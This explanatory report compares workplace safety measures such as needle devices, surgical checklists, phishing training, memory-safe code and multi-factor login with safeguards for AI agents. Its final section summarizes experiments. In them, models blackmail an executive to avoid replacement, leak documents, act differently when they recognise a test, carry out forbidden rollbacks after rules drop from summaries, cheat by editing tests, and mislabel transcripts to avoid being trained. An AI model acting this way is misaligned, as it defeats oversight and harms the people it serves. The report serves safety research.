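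Among hospitals that bought safer needles, injuries fell more in those that removed the old ones than in one that kept them available. In two studies, hospitals trained their staff and then removed the old devices, and needle injuries fell by 80% and 51%. A Texas hospital left the old devices within reach, and its injuries fell by 22%. Dyreborg and colleagues rate the Texas study as low quality, but they conclude from comparisons like this one that engineering works best when it doesn't depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". Their pooled figures support this conclusion less well than the individual studies do. In the studies that followed injuries over time, the odds ratio was nearly the same for engineering that needed a decision (0.55) and engineering that didn't (0.58).

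Staff at one medical center seldom used mobile lifts for moving patients, and injuries didn't change. Staff at a community hospital also seldom used the lifts, but reported injuries dropped immediately, probably because the institution had begun charging each clinical unit for its own injuries, which discouraged people from reporting them. A company that penalizes teams for agent incidents could likewise see reported incidents fall because teams report fewer of them.

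Some of the largest effects came from rules. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory, gave offenders two warnings and then fired them. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. This is a before-and-after count at one company, but the size and duration of the drop make it hard to dismiss. Unlike most rules, this one carried a certain penalty and was easy to check, since anyone could see whether a worker was wearing goggles.

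At a Swedish telephone company, drivers met three times in small groups to discuss road safety, and the company agreed to follow up on their suggestions. Their odds of an accident fell by about half (odds ratio 0.53). An information campaign at the same company, with films and pamphlets, did not measurably reduce accidents (odds ratio 1.39, with an interval that includes 1).

The effects of laws varied in the same way. Needle injuries fell by about a third after a US law required safer needle devices. Dyreborg and colleagues consider this the clearest result among the laws they reviewed. A law requiring training for surface miners produced no convincing reduction in injuries.

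The review can't rule out that researchers published their successes and not their failures. Companies also tend to act after a bad year, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. For example, a redesigned production line at a paper mill cut the odds of an accident by more than half, but that department had started with about six times the accident rate of the comparison department. Evidence has since grown slowly in at least one area, the safety of young workers. The *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers' Safety* found only three studies with safety outcomes, too few to support a conclusion.

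### The same checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist is almost purely a rule, because nothing physically stops a surgeon who skips it. It has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

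Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded the outcomes of 3,733 operations before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical safety checklist. In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used it, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate went from 3.86%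 to 3.82%.

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the eight hospitals. Its odds ratio for death was 0.91, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which is compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth but not with a halving. The mix of patients doesn't explain the difference either. About 60% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, where deaths are rare, but the death rate among admitted patients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

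The way hospitals introduced the checklist is a better explanation. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector. The researchers visited every site and, before the checklist arrived, told each local leader where that hospital was falling short. Ontario required no team training before public reporting began, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational program.

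The Ontario hospitals' self-reported compliance was never below 98% after June 2010. Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, didn't believe it, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also had doubts and cited a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The ministry got the reports of completed checklists it had asked for, but that doesn't mean the teams had the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

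In the Dutch figures, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist and didn't fall among the rest. This difference doesn't prove that the checklist works when people use it, because teams are most likely to skip it when a patient is already dying. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a Nepalese neurosurgical center, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. Comparing completed with uncompleted checklists therefore partly compares planned operations with emergencies.

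The original study may also have overstated the effect, because it had no control group and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital in a high-income country, teams performed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may explain the drop, since the hospital had no formal team briefings before the study, but the researchers' attention may also explain it.

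Part of the improvement came from a change to the system. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. In a hospital where infections had been very common, this change alone could explain much of the benefit.

Later studies haven't settled the argument. In 2019, Urbach and Dimick debated Haynes and Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* The only randomized trial they discuss, in two Norwegian hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant drop in deaths, and it left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training, but there was no effect statewide. Urbach and Dimick attribute the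 difference to selection, because hospitals that finished the program were probably improving already. Haynes and Gawande largely accept the point, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool.

The strongest national evidence for the surgical checklist comes from Scotland. Hospitals there introduced it with careful support, and deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement, so a general rise in the quality of care is a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a wider safety program, so how much it contributed is unknown.

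The evidence suggests that a checklist probably helps when an organization puts time and authority behind it, and that a mandate without that support mostly produces paperwork. England's experience was similar to Ontario's. Haynes and Gawande report that an early mandate in England led to very high rates of documentation but only patchy meaningful use.

### Phishing training and login keys

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake page. Many organizations send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an eight-month experiment on this practice with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The experiment randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of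 training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. Every employee received one imitation email a month.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This effect was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between emails. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

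An attacker often needs only one victim, so a small improvement helps even less. Suppose an email fools 14% of untrained employees and 12% of trained ones, close to the trial's averages. If the attacker sends it to ten people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 78% without training (1 − 0.86¹⁰) and 72% with it (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had just taken the compulsory yearly security course clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

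The trial covered one organization and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The error page may also have taught the control group something. But other studies had similar results. In Lain and colleagues' *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of a company's participants saw a training page after clicking. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that training helps a little, but as a periodic reminder. Employees rarely read the content, and forcing them to take the training did not help.

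In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied why the same people keep clicking on phishing emails, using records of 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers estimate that the click and the training page that followed it account for between 1.4 and 7.1 points of this 11-point gap, and attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. That conclusion fits the low estimate better than the high one. They also found that some training pages worked much better than others, especially those that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails, so the weak average result may partly reflect weak pages.

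The engineered alternative is a phishing-resistant login key, a small device that an employee uses when signing in. The browser passes the website's address to the key, which produces a response valid only for that address. Even if a fake page fools an employee into pressing the key's button, the response won't open the real account. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct site gives similar but weaker protection, because a determined employee can copy the password out by hand.

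Ho and colleagues think that such tools probably offer a better return than training, though they note that the tools have usability problems of their own. The trial didn't test them, so the case for security keys rests on how they work, not on measured results. That case is strong for stolen passwords, but it doesn't extend to an employee who opens a harmful attachment or pays a false invoice. And if the company lets people who forget their key log in with a password instead, an attacker can still use a stolen one.

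### What carries over to agents

The question of whether someone has to choose to use a safeguard applies well to AI agents too. A read-only mode that a user can select for an agent is like a safer needle stocked beside the old one, while an access key that never had permission to delete anything is like a shelf with only the safer needles. Replit made separate databases standard, so users no longer had to choose them, but the forum reply about pointing a live app at the development database shows how a user could undo that separation.

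The threat of discipline can make rules work for the employees who manage an AI agent, but not for the agent itself. The Norwegian eye-protection rule worked on people who could lose their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, and a threat in its instructions is only one more instruction. The employees who hand out access keys can be disciplined, and a company can check their work almost as easily as a foreman can spot a missing pair of goggles. For example, a program can verify every night that no agent holds a key to live customer data. A rule such as "Teams must consider the risks before deploying an agent" is closer to the Ontario mandate, and a company that asks its teams whether they have complied should expect nearly all of them to say yes.

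Software can also enforce the checklist items that a program can check. A surgeon can tick a box without counting the sponges, but a harness can block a database migration until a test restore has succeeded. Software can't do the same for the surgical team's discussion of what might go wrong, which may have been the most valuable part of the checklist.

The phishing trials are poor evidence of what training can do for a model. Training failed in San Diego largely because people closed the page, which a model can't do. Once a developer changes a model's behavior, every copy has the change. Three models refused all of Fokou's attacks, which suggests that the benefit can be far larger than 1.7 points. But a thousand copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas when a phishing email reaches a thousand employees, some will notice and report it.

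The large effects of engineered safeguards in workplaces should be applied most cautiously to AI agents. Nurses want to avoid pricking themselves, and the needle can't adapt to its cover. A safeguard that cuts injuries by two thirds under those conditions could do much worse against an agent that responds to a refusal by trying something else. Of the three fields, only phishing involves an opponent who adapts, and there the quality of the email mattered far more than the reader's training. A login key still works against a better-written email because its check doesn't depend on the wording. By the same reasoning, a limit on an agent should work better when it depends on the agent's permissions than when it depends on another program's judgment of what the agent wrote.

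## What happened when software makers built security in

Computer security engineers preferred to rely on permissions rather than judgment long before anyone built an AI agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of that preference. Almost fifty years later, the US government began urging software companies to build security into their products instead of leaving it to customers. Some companies that made this change have since published figures from before and after it.

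### Eight principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on the hardware and software structures that protect information. They proposed eight design principles, which apply easily to agents.

| Principle | Meaning | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | The harness offers five tools instead of fifty |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless somebody has granted it | The agent can open only the folders on a list |
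| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time | The harness checks the hundredth command as strictly as the first |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | The limit holds even if the model has read the harness's code |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys for a sensitive action | A deletion needs the agent's request and a person's approval |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the access its task needs | An agent that writes sales reports can read the sales data but not change it |
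| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Development and the live site have separate databases |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | An approval request states plainly what the agent will delete |

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Under this principle, engineers list the actions a system permits rather than those it forbids, because somebody complains if a missing entry blocks a legitimate action, but nobody may notice if one allows a harmful action. The password files missing from Fokou's rules were an omission of the second kind, which went unnoticed until a test found it.

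The principles describe good designs but give companies no reason to pay for them. By the 2020s, engineers had taught the principles for decades, yet companies were still selling products with the same default password on every unit.

### From the customer's job to the manufacturer's

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Customers had traditionally received products with loose security settings and a guide to tightening them. The agencies wanted manufacturers to make the tight settings the default and to take responsibility for their customers' security. An October update expanded the document from 14 pages to 36, partly because of feedback from hundreds of people and organizations, according to Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation.

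In one of the guidance's three main principles, CISA and its partners told companies to build the leadership and organizational structure that secure products require. So even the best-known official case for better design included an organizational rule.

CISA followed the guidance with a voluntary pledge in 2024, aimed mainly at makers of business software. Companies that signed promised to work toward seven goals within a year:

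- increase customers' use of multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password
- reduce default passwords
- reduce at least one entire class of software flaw
- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report flaws
- put fuller data into public reports of flaws
- give customers better evidence of intrusions into their systems

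CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* commits companies only to a good-faith effort and has no legal force. Each company chooses which class of flaw to reduce.

### Android and memory safety

The best figures on removing a class of flaw come from Android, Google's phone operating system. Programs written in C or C++ manage the computer's memory directly, so a mistake can let a program write past the end of the space it reserved or keep using space it has already released. An attacker may be able to exploit such a mistake to take over the device. The Rust language has rules that prevent most of these errors. Its compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a program the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules, however experienced or tired the programmer was. Java and Kotlin also protect memory, by other means.

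Android's developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Changing only the new code still matters because, as Google (2024) explains, most flaws are in new or recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the older ones. If flaws survive for λ years on average, the share remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ). With an average of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation, about 14% remain after five years (e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 0.135), so five-year-old code would have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes that researchers measured in open-source projects, the ratio is 3.4. In both cases, the number of flaws of one kind falls quickly once programmers stop adding them.

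Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Their number also fell while the codebase grew, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to 36 in 2024, which Google projected from the 27 found by September. That is a drop of 84%. Some of the fall in the share came from growth in other flaws, which these figures put at roughly 70 in 2019 and 114 in 2024.

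Google was also making its old C and C++ code safer during those years, which it suggests may be why the decline was even steeper than in its simulation. Comparing languages within Android partly avoids that problem. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and a rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. But even if five or six flaws were typical for that much Rust code, its rate would still be hundreds of times lower. A shorter search seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

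The change seems to have saved work as well. Google's developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes of similar size needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though teams may have chosen Rust for parts of the system that suited it. If the savings are real, Android is an unusually favorable case for built-in limits, because Google apparently improved safety and saved work at the same time. A company that narrows an AI agent's access may lose some of the agent's useful work in exchange for safety.

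### Where the guarantee stops

Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The one flaw that Vander Stoep counts was in an unsafe block in software that reads image files. Google fixed it before any public release, and a separate safeguard in Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it. The allocator also turned a silent error into a visible crash, but Android's crash reports didn't show the cause clearly, which slowed the response. Google has since fixed the reports and begun work on a training module about unsafe code. Training therefore remains part of the program for the small portion of code where programmers can still make the memory errors that Rust otherwise prevents.

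The guarantee also depends on the people who write the language's own libraries. In November 2026, Bae reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that a Microsoft team had found memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Ordinary "safe" code could trigger some of them. Programmers who followed every rule were relying on unsafe code that someone else had written incorrectly. Similarly, the harness in an agent system can spare users from supervising the model closely, but an error in the harness affects all of them.

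Newer figures will be harder to interpret because AI tools now find flaws much faster. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that number doesn't show that Android has become less safe. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found, so a rise in total flaws or memory-safety flaws could now reflect better searching. Google has meanwhile extended its approach to the Pixel 10's modem, where engineers replaced one risky component with a Rust version (Google, *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband*).

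### Turning on the second login step

Google had offered multi-factor login as an option since 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers, Grzegorz Milka, told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on for people who hadn't asked for it. In February 2022 the company said it had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and that account compromises among them had fallen by half.

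Fewer than one user in ten had accepted after seven years of invitations, while a new default reached 150 million people in about a year. The evidence on account compromises is weaker than the Android evidence. Google published the percentage drop without the underlying rates or a comparison group of similar accounts it had left alone. It also started with accounts that already had a backup way to verify the owner, and those owners may have been more careful than most.

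If the drop was about half, many attacks still succeeded. A fake page can ask for a one-time code as well as a password and pass both to the real site within seconds. Malicious software can also steal the record that keeps a browser logged in, which gives the thief access without having to log in. Login keys protect against the fake page but not against theft of this record. Users could also turn the second step off, just as people could still choose the old needle when the safer one was stocked beside it.

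Other companies have removed that choice. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* link to a notice in which Microsoft told business customers to enable multi-factor login by October 15, 2024. They also link to an announcement by Snowflake, a data storage company, that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Snowflake had long offered multi-factor login, but in 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to take data from many customers whose accounts didn't have it turned on. Like Replit, Snowflake made an available protection compulsory after customers had publicly lost data.

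### What management had to do

Neither case is a controlled experiment, and in both a company was reporting on its own decision. Still, Android allows a useful comparison of Google before and after 2019. Before then, Google already had skilled security staff, code review and large programs for finding flaws. If good organization were enough to prevent memory errors, it should have prevented them at Google. Google estimates that memory-safety flaws make up about 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry. It also says that the older method of searching for flaws with automated tests required "constant pressure" on teams to run the tests and fix the flaws they found.

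But managers had to choose the new languages and keep paying for them. Google built tools that let Rust work alongside existing C++ code, gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose, and trained its developers. In its simulation, Google assumed that the switch would take ten years. From 2020 to 2022, Google's developers added far more C++ than Rust to Android, and Rust moved slightly ahead only in 2025. A manager who wanted quick results could have ended the program in its third year.

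A memory-safe language depends on far fewer people than a rule does. Google needed a few managers to adopt one and stand by that decision, and reviewers to check the unsafe 4% carefully. By the same reasoning, a company should supervise the people who issue agents' access keys and maintain the harness before reminding every employee to be careful.

One part of the Android strategy may not work for AI agents. Google could leave old code alone because its flaws became rarer with time, but an access key grants the same access until it expires or someone revokes it. A company that restricts only its new agents could therefore keep all the risk from its old ones.

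### Whether the pledge did anything

By April 2025 more than 250 companies had signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300. Signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements in the first six months (*These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*). Nobody has compared them with similar companies that didn't sign, so it is unclear how much they would have improved anyway.

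Critics say voluntary pledges reward easy goals, and CISA's wording allows such goals. A company must "measurably increase" the use of multi-factor login, but CISA set no minimum, so an increase from 10% to 11% could qualify. A company can also choose to reduce a class of flaw it was already reducing. Publishing a policy on reporting flaws may require little more than legal drafting and a web page. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments and that industry executives pushed back. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that an industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, was happy that CISA had taken its feedback. Companies also report their own progress, as Ontario's hospitals did when they claimed nearly perfect use of the surgical checklist.

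Defenders of CISA's pledge can reply that it was voluntary and that a stricter one might have attracted very few companies. Jack Cable, one of the CISA advisers behind it, said in the agency's announcement that the goals addressed some of the most pervasive threats CISA saw. Public commitments also give customers something to ask about when they buy. Some signatories made difficult changes, too. Snowflake decided to block password-only logins, which meant inconveniencing paying customers, though after the thefts it had its own reasons to do so.

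The critics' case is stronger so far. The pledge may have given companies a useful deadline, but the strongest measures can be explained without it. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared safer software to seat belts and crumple zones in cars. The comparison arguably supports the critics, since American carmakers put seat belts in every new car only after federal law required them.

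The program's official standing declined soon after the pledge. Cable left CISA in January 2025. In March the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the pledge. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design program, resigned in April. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". By June more than a third of CISA's staff had left and many of its dealings with industry were on hold, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). CISA now labels its announcement of the pledge as archived. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was still recovering from the cuts in October 2026, when it issued a new strategic plan and promised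 closer partnerships.

Lord and Zabierek moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in July 2025, MeriTalk reported. In November 2026 they started a nonprofit. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the industry's incentives still reward speed to market over customers' safety. They add that the flaws AI tools are now finding had been in products for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago.

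## Experiments that give agents rules, roles and permission to stop

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task hundreds of times and change only one sentence of its instructions. Because the agent's tools and access stay the same, these experiments show how far wording alone can change its behavior. Historical cases such as the Therac-25 accidents don't allow this kind of test, because nobody can rerun them with one memo changed.

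### Prohibitions with no alternative

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a well-known early test by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that rules reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. Researchers put a model in charge of a fictional company's email and told it to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive with different goals would replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. When the researchers added three rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, the rate fell to 37%. In a second scenario, Opus 4 leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival company in 96% of runs. The same rules, one of which forbade such leaks, reduced the rate only to 75%.

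The scenario was a hard test for any rule. The researchers had implied that persuasion had already failed and that the model couldn't reach the chief executive or the board in time. A model that obeyed the rules therefore had to give up its goal.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, and the improvement over earlier models came from training. In one experiment, training a model on examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the examples to include ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%.

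The perfect scores may overstate how safely the models behave, though. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic wrote that the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behavior. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

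### Rules that drop out of the record

When a session grows too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older material with a summary, and rules left out of that summary can no longer help the agent. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary*, using summaries that described the task but omitted the rules. They collected 1,800 simulated runs from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7, hy4-preview, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. They counted a violation only when a forbidden action took effect in the simulation, so intending one or making a blocked attempt didn't count.

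The first 1,200 runs covered six tasks. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary omitted the rules, and whether the harness gave the agent a tool it could use to break them. The agent always had an authorized way to proceed. The 600 runs without the forbidden tool had no violations, which is true almost by definition. With the tool, agents broke the rules in 55% of runs when the summary omitted them and in 9.3% when they could still read them. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% in runs with both the tool and the incomplete summary.

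Ying and colleagues conclude that a dangerous tool does little harm while the rules stay visible. However, their totals imply an exception in one task, the recovery of a missing software file. That task had 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined the tool with omitted rules, so at least 28 violations must have come from agents that could read the rules. The whole experiment had exactly 28 such violations, so all of them came from this task.

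| Condition | Violations in the file-recovery task | Violations in the other five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available, rules visible | 28 of 50 runs | 0 of 250 runs |
| Tool available, rules omitted | 50 of 50 runs | 115 of 250 runs |
| No forbidden tool | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 500 runs |

The rule in the file-recovery task required agents to use only their own lab's resources and to report the task as blocked if the documented checks failed. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek and MiniMax went to an outside source in 28 of 30 runs despite this rule, while the other two models obeyed it in all 20 of their runs. The wording may be part of the reason. The model had to work out which sources were off limits, whereas the rule in an email task named the forbidden action, deleting messages. Obeying the file-recovery rule also meant giving up on the file, while the email agent only had to wait for its user's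 confirmation.

On ten further tasks, when the task was urgent, the tool was available and the rules were omitted, agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax. When the researchers repeated the 250 runs with the full instructions visible, there were no violations. On four of these tasks, they also tested a summary that kept the rules. Agents broke the rules in none of 100 runs with that summary, compared with 87 of 100 with the summary that omitted them.

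In one of the ten tasks, the agent had to plan how to roll back a live service to an earlier version. Its instructions forbade it from carrying out the plan and told it to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The check failed, and the summary mentioned that a direct rollback was available but left out the ban. The model hy4-preview carried out the rollback. When the summary included the ban, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

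This is strong evidence that written rules can work. Still, no violations in 250 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2% (3/250), which would matter to a company that runs thousands of such tasks. The researchers also made the summaries incomplete on purpose, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary harnesses lose rules. But it does suggest that a harness should store the rules separately and restore them after each summary, since putting a rule in capital letters doesn't help once a summary has left it out.

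### An exit that works

Some agents break rules because the task can't be done properly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the tasks' written descriptions. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter puzzles, each in two versions, and the researchers tried it on eight models.

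On one version of the puzzles, the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under one of the looser prompts, even though that prompt forbade changing the tests. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and GPT-5's rate fell to 1%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, a similar change reduced cheating much less, from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

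The harness may explain part of this weak result. The strict prompt included an instruction to stop, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and prompting the model to try again. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the run immediately by using a phrase that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option came with its own instruction, so wording could account for some of the drop.

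The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. That model cheated mainly by editing the tests, so making them read-only worked well. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in other ways that read-only files don't prevent, such as writing code that recognized a particular test. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero in every model on which it was tried, but it also made the models worse at legitimate tasks.

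*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a simple model of why the option to stop can matter so much. On each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely or cross a boundary. Suppose it can't finish within the rules, and that on each attempt it has a constant probability *e* of crossing the boundary and *g* of stopping. If it can keep trying forever, the probability that it eventually crosses is *e*/(*e* + *g*). With *e* at 2% and no option to stop, the agent is certain to cross eventually. If it also stops on 18% of attempts, the probability falls to 10% (0.02/0.20), although its chance of crossing on each attempt is still 2%. With no option to stop but a limit of ten attempts, the probability would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

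Bouke also points out that ImpossibleBench didn't count how often models used the exit, so some of the runs without cheating may have been honest failures. Only 26 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations Bouke examined treated safe stopping as a main outcome.

Agents that are allowed to stop may leave work undone. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an order. The correct label was "noncompliant", but they told each judge that the company that made it, such as Anthropic, would use that label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. A stricter definition of compliance cut this to 6.7%, mostly because the model gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls. With the same definition, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls.

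When the researchers kept the original definition but added an option to decline, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 4.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 82.2% to 26.7%, though none of the Claude judges gave a correct label. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views, so these rates are not typical. But they suggest that an option to decline helps less when the model has a reason to favor a particular result, since a model that declines gives up its influence over the outcome.

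### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, which raises the question of whether organizational rules can address safety failures. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, then tested the kinds of measures a manager might try with those teams. The study used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and measure.

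In the first task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set two goals, to catch 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to favor one goal because they could not meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

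In the basic team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The table shows each arrangement's improvement over the basic team, in percentage points of cases caught.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
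|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorized it to change any file. The safety document set out the safety requirements for the whole system, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work.

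Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases on this task than basic teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of that difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents that each work on one part may never run the assembled program, so none of them discovers that it misses patients. An agent that does discover this may ignore it, excuse it or say that another agent should fix it. A separate model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 3.9 points.

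The same adjustment removed most of the safety lead's advantage but almost none of the document's. The lead apparently helped by getting someone to test and repair the program, and the document by making the agents more cautious about their own parts. The researchers didn't assign these behaviors at random, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

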